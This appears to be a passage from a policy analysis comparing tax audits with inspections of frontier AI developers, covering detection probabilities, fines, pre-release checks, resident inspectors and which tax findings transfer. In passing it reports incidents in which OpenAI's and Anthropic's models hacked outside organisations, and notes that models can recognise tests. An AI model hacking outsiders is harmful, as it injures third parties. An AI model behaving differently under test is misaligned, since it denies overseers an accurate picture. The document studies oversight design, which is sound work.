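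A published order for breaking ties can also help. The inspectorate could draw an order by lottery and announce that it will follow it when developers look equally bad. The first seven on the list then know they will be inspected if they cheat, so they comply. Once they visibly comply, the next seven are at the front, and so on. The argument fails if the inspectorate can't tell from outside who has started to comply. That is a serious weakness for AI, because most safety work happens inside the company, and a developer may rank badly just because its products are unusual.

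### Checking a few duties at a time

Inspectors can also visit every developer but check only some of its duties. Suppose that each developer has n duties, an inspector draws m of them at random in each round, and a check finds a violation of that duty with probability d. If a violation stays open to discovery for c rounds, the chance of detecting it is:

1 − (1 − d × m/n)<sup>c</sup>

After full inspections of the six largest developers, the inspectorate has 440 inspector-weeks left, or about 18 for each of the 24 smaller ones. If there are 12 duties and each takes five inspector-weeks to check, a full inspection takes 60 inspector-weeks. With three inspector-weeks of preparation per developer, the inspectors can check three duties at every smaller developer each year, using 432 of the remaining 440 inspector-weeks.

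The formula assumes that missing a violation in one round doesn't affect the chance of finding it in the next. This is too optimistic if the developer has hidden the violation well. In the worst case, inspectors find half of all violations whenever they check the right duty and never find the other half. The chance of finding a violation is then d × (1 − (1 − m/n)<sup>c</sup>). The table gives the results of both formulas for three duties out of 12.

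| Rounds | Each check is a fresh chance | Half of violations can never be found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23% | 22% |
| 3 | 33% | 29% |
| 4 | 41% | 34% |

With three rounds, the detection probability exceeds the required 25% on either assumption. This again requires lasting records and inspections that cover past years.

These small checks are no better than a lottery for full inspections at finding a single violation, since the inspectors spend about the same time in total. They are much better at finding developers that neglect many duties. If a developer breaks four of its 12 duties, a check of three duties has a 43% chance of finding at least one violation within a year. Seven full inspections among 24 developers would have a 27% chance, because most developers would get no visit.

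The inspectorate should draw the duties separately for each developer, so that one company's inspection doesn't reveal what inspectors will check at the next. It also has to resist dropping the duties that are hardest to check, since companies would soon notice that inspectors never asked about them.

### A plan for the 24 smaller developers

The best plan in this example combines checks of a few duties with some concentration and a watch list.

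| Work each year | Inspector-weeks |
|---|---|
| Full inspections of five of the six largest developers, drawn by lottery | 300 |
| Checks of three duties at each of the 24 smaller developers | 432 |
| Full follow-up at one smaller developer after a serious finding | 48 |
| Reserve for return visits and urgent reports | 20 |

Leaving out one of the six largest developers each year reduces their detection probability from 50% to 42%, which is still well above 25%. Inspectors use the time saved for the follow-up, in which they check the nine duties they skipped the first time. If several developers deserve a follow-up, the one with the most serious finding should get it. Using ranking in this limited way gives developers little to gain from collusion.

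The inspectorate should reserve one of its three checks for duties that leave little lasting evidence, such as keeping enough staff on duty to watch for misuse of a model. Suppose that two of the 12 duties are of this kind. The inspectorate announces that it will check one of the two at every developer each year, but not which one. A violation of either then has a 50% chance of being checked and a 25% chance of being detected within the year, which is just enough for deterrence. The other two checks cover the remaining ten duties. With four years of records, a violation of one of these has about a 30% chance of being detected, even if half of such violations can never be found.

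On these assumptions, all 24 smaller developers comply, while the seven full inspections deterred none of them. Most of the improvement comes from the records, which let inspectors catch a violation in any of four years of checks. The plan depends on fines that carry interest. It also assumes that inspectors can go back four years without spending more time on each duty. If going back doubled the time, they could check only one duty at each developer each year, and most violations would be profitable again.

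Several kinds of violation would remain profitable:

- Violations by a developer that keeps its gain. The plan doesn't reach the 33% detection that this requires. Under the EU's current rules, it would deter only violations worth up to about a quarter of the expected fine.
- Well-hidden violations. If concealment cuts the finding rate to 30%, four years of checks detect about 18% of violations of the ten duties with lasting records.
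- Violations by a start-up that expects to close, or to have no money left, before inspectors reach the right record.
- Violations by a developer that expects the inspectorate to shrink. The plan relies on inspectors who will still be there in four years, and the IRS lost about a third of its revenue agents in one.

The plan could also fail if many developers broke the rules at once. If all 24 violated one duty each, inspectors would find two to six violations in the first year but could fully follow up only one. The inspectorate would need temporary help in its first years, perhaps from hired auditors whose assignments it chooses, so that the first developers it catches don't go unpunished.

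## Where the comparison with tax fails

The plan for the 24 smaller developers treats a broken safety rule much like unpaid tax. It assumes that inspectors can establish whether a violation happened, and that a fine with interest makes up for finding it years later. For some AI duties, neither assumption holds. AI inspections differ from ordinary tax audits in six important ways, although some of these differences are smaller for audits of very large corporations.

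### Duties that are open to argument

A tax auditor is usually trying to establish the definite amount a taxpayer owes, even if the law is complicated. Many duties on developers of advanced AI have no such definite answer. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories accept that appropriate safety measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", though they may use something less advanced if it conclusively rules out systemic risk. An inspector and a developer could argue for months about what the state of the art is and what counts as conclusive.

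The Code also covers the criteria a developer uses to decide how much systemic risk to accept, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An inspector can check that a developer has written such criteria and followed them, but the law has no table for checking whether they are strict enough.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026, the AI Office was questioning both companies about these incidents and had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

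Vague duties weaken deterrence because a regulator may also punish developers that complied. Suppose an inspection leads to a fine for a violator with probability d and for a compliant developer with probability b. If a violator keeps its gain, complying pays only when:

q × (d − b) × F ≥ g

In the €200 million example, with a fine of €600 million and d at 50%, the regulator has to inspect 67% of developers a year if it never fines a compliant one. If it wrongly fines 10% of the compliant developers it inspects, it has to inspect 83%. At 20%, even inspecting every developer every year would not be enough, because complying does too little to reduce the chance of a fine.

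Tax is less clear-cut than this objection assumes, at least for big companies. *The Effect of CAP on Tax Aggressiveness*, by Dunbar and Duxbury, points out that these companies take positions on hundreds of items each year with varying degrees of uncertainty. They also set money aside in case the tax authority disagrees. Courts have had decades to work out what vague tax rules mean in practice. AI law will become clearer in the same way, but in 2026 it has hardly any decided cases.

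Until it does, the regulator shouldn't rely on very large fines or automatic watch lists to enforce duties that require judgement. It can reserve them for missing documents, false statements and broken promises. For a doubtful risk assessment, it should first order a correction, then fine the developer if the developer ignores the order.

The regulator can also turn some questions of judgement into questions of fact by making developers commit to a response before they see the results. A developer might state that if its model solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, it will add certain safeguards before release. The regulator can argue about the 20% beforehand. If the model then scores 26%, an inspector only has to check whether the developer added those safeguards before release.

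### Harm that nobody can repay

If the IRS discovers unpaid tax after three years, it can collect the money with interest, and the public has lost little. No later payment can undo a catastrophe such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help, and the developer probably couldn't pay for the damage.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares suing people after they cause harm with regulating them beforehand. It considers four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party responsible can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, but badly when the damage exceeds what a company owns or when victims can't trace the cause. Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment usually call for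 direct rules.

In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out the argument formally. A company spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The company has assets A, and victims sue successfully with probability s. It chooses x to make its expected cost as small as possible:

x + p(x) × s × min(h, A)

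The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, a larger possible harm gives the company no further reason to be careful. A developer with €20 billion in assets would take the same care over a possible €30 billion accident as over a €3 trillion one.

For example, suppose this developer's model could cause €500 billion in damage, and a €100 million test would cut the chance of that from 0.2% to 0.1%. The test would save the public €500 million on average. But the developer can lose only its €20 billion, so even if victims always sue successfully, the test would save it just €20 million on average, and it skips the test. Raising damages or fines for the accident itself would not help, because the developer couldn't pay them.

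A rule that requires the test solves this problem. The developer then gains €80 million by skipping the test, which is the cost of the test minus the €20 million benefit. A €600 million fine deters the developer if the regulator detects just over 13% of violations. The fine only has to outweigh the cost of the precaution, which is far smaller than the possible damage and well within what the developer can pay.

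In Shavell's model, a regulator that can't tell how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Using rules and lawsuits together is generally better, because the threat of a lawsuit makes some dangerous companies do more than the rules require. The rules can then be somewhat looser. But if potential damage is far above a company's assets, lawsuits add little, and the regulator shouldn't relax its rules on the grounds that victims can sue. Insurance doesn't reliably solve this problem either, because a company that can't lose more than it owns has less reason to buy cover for larger losses (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

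Finding a violation within four years may still deter a developer from breaking an ordinary rule, but it isn't good enough for a model with dangerous abilities. The regulator therefore also has to check such a model's main safety tests before release, or before employees begin to use the model widely. It shouldn't leave these checks to random selection. According to BCLP, the Code already requires developers to give the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market. The Office can also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan. The 300 inspector-weeks that the plan sets aside for the largest developers would cover 20 checks of 15 inspector-weeks each.

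Checks before release cause delay, so a regulator can't justify them for every release. In the earlier example of a model that brings in €10 billion a year, a two-week wait postpones about €385 million in sales. The delay is worthwhile if the check lowers the chance of the €500 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, an expected saving of €500 million. If a check on a minor update lowers it by only 0.001 points, the expected saving is €5 million.

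### Models that change within weeks

A tax return describes a year that is over, so the facts stay the same however long the audit takes. An AI model may get new training, tools or safeguards while inspectors are writing their report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Suppose each week brings a 10% chance of a change that invalidates a safety finding. If five inspectors need 12 weeks for a full inspection, a finding from their first day has a 28% chance of still being valid when they finish. After a year, the chance is below 1%. At that rate, the reviews of the risk framework that the Code requires at least every 12 months are far too infrequent to keep track of the models themselves.

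But past conduct doesn't change. As long as the records survive, an inspector can check whether a developer ran a test on 3 March and which version it tested. The tax approach therefore still works for deciding whether a developer broke a rule, though it works badly for deciding whether the current model is safe.

For model tests, an inspectorate should therefore measure the chance of a check per major release rather than per year. Brundage and colleagues recommend deep periodic reviews of slow-changing areas such as management and safety culture, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automatic monitoring of fast-changing parts of the system. For instance, a regulator could receive an automatic notice whenever a developer turns off a safeguard it relied on in its risk report.

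### Inspections that bring in no money

Tax authorities can defend their budgets by pointing to audit revenue, which can be many times the cost of the audits. An AI inspectorate that worked perfectly would collect no fines, so a finance ministry might conclude that it does nothing useful.

Revenue is a poor measure of enforcement even for tax. Slemrod points out that the costs of tax enforcement matter too, just as it isn't optimal to station a police officer on every street corner. An extra dollar of tax only moves from the taxpayer to the state, while the auditor's working hours are a real cost to society. A good tax authority should therefore also consider how its audits affect fairness and the economy. This makes tax audits and AI inspections more alike in theory, but a tax official can still present a revenue figure in a budget meeting.

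An AI inspectorate can't replace this figure with a simple estimate of the disasters it prevents. Twenty inspectors at €400,000 each cost €8 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost €500 billion, they pay for themselves by reducing its annual probability by 1 in 62,500. Nobody could measure so small a change, and the same argument would justify almost any budget.

The advice to send tax auditors where another hour brings in the most money therefore doesn't apply to AI inspections. It would lead inspectors to large companies with easily proven paperwork violations. The inspectorate should report what it can measure, such as the violation rate in random samples, its own finding rate, and how long developers take to correct problems. An industry levy would also make its budget depend less on annual arguments about results.

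### Risks that inspectors don't know about

Inspectors can't check for a danger they don't know about. Developers see new models months before anyone else and will often be the first to notice an unexpected ability. Tax authorities face a version of this problem, since taxpayers know their own incomes better than auditors do, but auditors at least know to look for hidden income. Even the developer of a new model may not know what it can do, partly because models can recognise tests.

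Punishing developers only for the dangers they know about could make them less willing to look for more. Suppose an optional test costs €5 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw that takes €200 million to fix. The expected cost of running it is €45 million. A developer that isn't responsible for flaws it never discovered can avoid that cost by skipping the test.

The regulator, too, sometimes knows something about the risk that companies don't, and Shavell extends his model to cover this case. An inspectorate that reads incident reports from 30 developers may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. It may also learn from a security agency how criminals are using models.

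Inspectors therefore can't work only from a fixed list, or judge their success only by the violations they planted or already know how to recognise. The regulator should require developers to search for new dangers and to report serious ones promptly. It shouldn't fine developers for newly discovered flaws that they report and deal with, but hiding such a flaw should be among the most heavily punished violations. Inspectors can also ask each developer's staff which risk worries them most, then check for that risk at the other developers without saying where the idea came from.

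### Rivals and governments

Hiding €1,000 of tax saves a taxpayer roughly the same amount whatever other people do, but the gain from skipping an AI safety test depends on what competitors do. Suppose a developer that skips a test while its rivals comply gains a lead worth €200 million. If its rivals all skip the test, the developer loses €400 million by waiting to run it. With a €600 million fine and no recovery of the gain, the regulator needs to detect 33% of violations in the first case and 67% in the second to make skipping unprofitable.

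At a detection rate of 50%, the industry could therefore settle into either full compliance or full cheating, as it could under a ranking rule. Tax has a milder form of this problem, since a restaurant that hides its sales can charge less than an honest one. In AI, a few weeks' lead may be worth much more than that price advantage.

The calculation behind the list of 26 assumed that each developer's gain from violating the rules stays the same. But if the four developers that face no inspections compete directly with the rest, their violations raise everyone else's gain. This is a strong argument against leaving some leading developers off the inspection list so that inspections deter the others. The regulator should treat close rivals as one group and start enforcing a new rule against all of them at the same time.

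National rivalry also affects punishment. A government may hesitate to slow down a company it considers vital in a race with another country. Most of the largest developers are American, so an EU decision against one can become a trade dispute. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. Developers will judge this threat partly by whether they think Brussels would risk American retaliation.

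Arms control gives some reason for doubt. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no state has yet demanded such an inspection.

Governments also protect favoured companies from tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion from Apple, and Ireland fought the order in court until it lost in 2024. An authority above the national level can therefore enforce rules that a government would rather not apply to a major employer, though here it took eight years. An AI regulator should publish in advance which findings lead to a restriction. Others could then see if it backed down, and a company would find it harder to claim that it had been singled out because of its home country.

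### Audits of the largest corporations

One could reply that most of these objections compare AI developers with the wrong taxpayers, and that the largest corporations are a closer match. These corporations are few and have excellent advisers. The IRS examines some of them almost continuously, and many disputes end in a negotiated settlement. Research on them should therefore predict how AI developers behave better than research on plumbers or pensioners.

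The most encouraging result comes from Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman (2012), who studied the taxes that public companies pay as a share of their profits. This share rose by nearly two percentage points, or 7%, when the probability of an audit roughly doubled from 19% to 37%. The researchers estimated audit probability mainly from company size and year. They adjusted for both in several ways, but this kind of estimate is less reliable than an experiment. The tax measure also reflects both legal tax avoidance and violations.

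More inspection doesn't always deter more. In *Tax Reporting Behavior Under Audit Certainty*, Ayers, Seidman and Towery (2019) studied an IRS programme that audited certain large companies every year. Teams of agents and specialists spent much of the year at each company's main offices. The IRS chose the companies mostly for their size and complexity.

*Taxpayer Behavior Under Audit Certainty*, an earlier summary, compared 405 companies that joined the programme between 2000 and 2011 with matched companies outside it. The new members did not start paying a higher rate of tax, but they did set aside more money for tax they might have to pay later, so their managers had noticed the change. The summary attributed larger settlements to the programme, but the 2019 version found no more deterrence or enforcement than under the ordinary audit process for large companies.

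The result suggests that going from a substantial chance of an audit to certainty adds little. It doesn't mean that audits have no effect, because some of the companies outside the programme also faced them. One likely reason is that even a certain audit won't examine every transaction. Another is that a company that can't avoid an audit no longer has to look innocent, and may file an aggressive return as a starting point for negotiation, as some rich taxpayers in Minnesota seem to have done.

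The same could happen with AI developers. Once the chance of a visit is high, extra inspector-weeks should go into raising the finding rate. Checks before release are still worthwhile at every developer with a dangerous model, because they can prevent harm even if they deter nobody.

Choi and Kim used generative AI to identify tax audits from American companies' disclosures. They found that tax avoidance fell by 4.23% after an audit and stayed lower for at least three years. The effect was stronger when several authorities audited a company at once. But share prices became about 3% more volatile, and companies cut investment in buildings and equipment during the audit and did not restore it afterwards. Choi and Kim attribute this partly to uncertainty about the audit's outcome.

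Companies that attract audits differ from those that don't, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. *The Impact of Legal Enforcement*, an earlier preliminary draft by DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2012), used confidential IRS data and found that corporations became more aggressive about tax for a few years after an audit. The two studies measure audits differently, and they leave doubt about whether auditing a large company improves its later behaviour.

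*Tax Audits and Accounting Labor Investment* finds that companies also respond to audits by employing more in-house accountants, which offsets some of the rise in their taxes. An AI developer would probably hire more compliance staff after an inspection. Those staff might keep better records or become better at defending weak ones, so a regulator shouldn't count the new jobs as evidence of safer models.

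Choi and Kim suggest faster audits to reduce the harm to investment. Ordinary audits of large American corporations took an average of 50 months from the filing of the return, not counting appeals, according to figures that Dunbar and Duxbury cite. An AI developer would release several new models in that time. An inspectorate could promise its main findings within 90 days and give reasons if it needs longer.

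### Settling questions before the return is filed

The IRS has also tried to shorten disputes through the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), which began in 2005 with 17 companies. During the year, a large company tells an IRS team about its important transactions, and the two sides try to agree on the tax treatment before the company files its return. If they settle everything, the IRS promises in writing to accept a return that follows the agreement, subject to a short review. Companies with a good record can move to a lighter version of the process.

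CAP resembles the AI Office's informal compliance talks, except that it has written terms and the IRS can remove a company that breaks them. A similar program would also suit AI duties that are open to argument. A developer could disclose the hardest questions in its risk assessment before release, and the regulator could say which answers it would accept.

There is little evidence that CAP makes companies more compliant. Dunbar and Duxbury compared participants with similar companies chosen by the IRS. Participants set aside less money for disputed tax, but perhaps only because they settled disputes sooner. They paid higher tax rates abroad and lower federal rates at home, and most other measures showed no difference. Participation was also voluntary, and companies with the most aggressive tax positions had good reason to avoid a programme that demanded full disclosure.

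CAP was also expensive. In 2013 the Treasury inspector found that CAP audits brought in $2,939 per staff hour, compared with $8,448 for traditional audits (de Widt, Mulligan and Oats, *The US Compliance Assurance Process*, 2019). In the same year GAO told the IRS to set measures and targets for the programme (Accounting Today, *GAO Finds IRS Corporate Tax Compliance Goals Vague*). By August 2016 CAP had 181 participants, and the following month the IRS stopped admitting new ones because of limited resources. It later reopened the programme with stricter conditions, and took applications for 2027 until 30 October 2026.

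The low revenue from the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) may partly reflect success, since a programme that prevents mistakes leaves fewer to correct. It may also mean that the IRS assigned its best auditors to companies that would have paid anyway. Because nobody knows which explanation is right, CAP is a good example of why an AI inspectorate needs measures other than revenue.

For AI, disclosure before release should be compulsory for the largest developers, since those that most need it wouldn't volunteer. Any agreement should cover only the facts the developer disclosed and should lapse when the model changes. A team that didn't negotiate the agreement should check those facts, because officials who spent months on it may be reluctant to find fault with it.

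Comparing AI developers with the largest corporations answers the first objection fairly well, because it shows how an authority can handle arguable rules and well-advised companies that know more than its own staff. But unpaid tax, however large, is only a loss of money, and a corporate return doesn't change during the audit. Other kinds of inspection are more useful for irreversible harm and fast-changing models.

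### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes. They watch daily operations instead of reconstructing them later from records. A plant also needs a licence before it can start. Nuclear inspection is a better precedent than tax auditing for developers whose systems could cause irreversible harm, because an inspector on site can learn of a dangerous change before the model reaches the public. But AI inspectors have much less to compare a new model with than nuclear inspectors do, because engineers largely agree on how a safe reactor should behave.

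Bank examination is a better model than tax audit for duties that require judgement. American supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks and can tell a bank to improve weak risk management before it has lost any money. But access alone isn't enough, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Resident AI inspectors would need the power to stop a release and a deadline for using that power.

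Placing two resident inspectors at each of the six largest developers would require 12 people. The work planned for the 24 smaller developers, along with follow-ups and the reserve, requires another 12 or 13, so the inspectorate would need about 25 inspectors instead of 20. The residents would replace the yearly full inspections and carry out the checks before release. They should rotate, as hired auditors should.

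### Which tax findings carry over

| Tax finding | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A low chance of detection can make cheating profitable even when fines are high | Yes | Large developers can make the same calculation, especially for duties with clear answers |
| Auditors miss evasion when they can't see the right records | Yes | Developers can also keep evidence out of the material they supply |
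| Taxpayers shift misreporting to items that nobody can verify | Probably | Developers have the same incentive, but nobody has measured it |
| Certain audits deter large companies no more than ordinary selection does | Probably | A visit deters only violations that inspectors are likely to find |
| People rarely hide income that a third party reports | With changes | Outsiders can confirm computing power and dates but seldom see how well a developer tested a model |
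| Random audits show how common evasion is | With changes | There are too few developers, so inspectors have to sample decisions inside them |
| Risk scores find more unpaid tax than a lottery | With changes | A new inspectorate has few past cases, and its score should predict harm instead of money |
| Many taxpayers report more for years after an audit | With changes | Findings about models go out of date quickly, and the evidence on large companies is mixed |
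| Companies and officials can settle doubtful questions before filing | With changes | Disclosure should be compulsory, and agreements should lapse when the model changes |
| Each dollar of audit revenue brings in several more from people who weren't audited | No | The figure depends on millions of taxpayers, while inspectors can reach most developers within a few years |
| An authority can find a violation years later and still recover what the public lost | No | Money can't undo a catastrophe, and the developer may not have enough of it |
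| Audit revenue shows whether the budget is well spent | No | A successful AI inspectorate may collect no fines |
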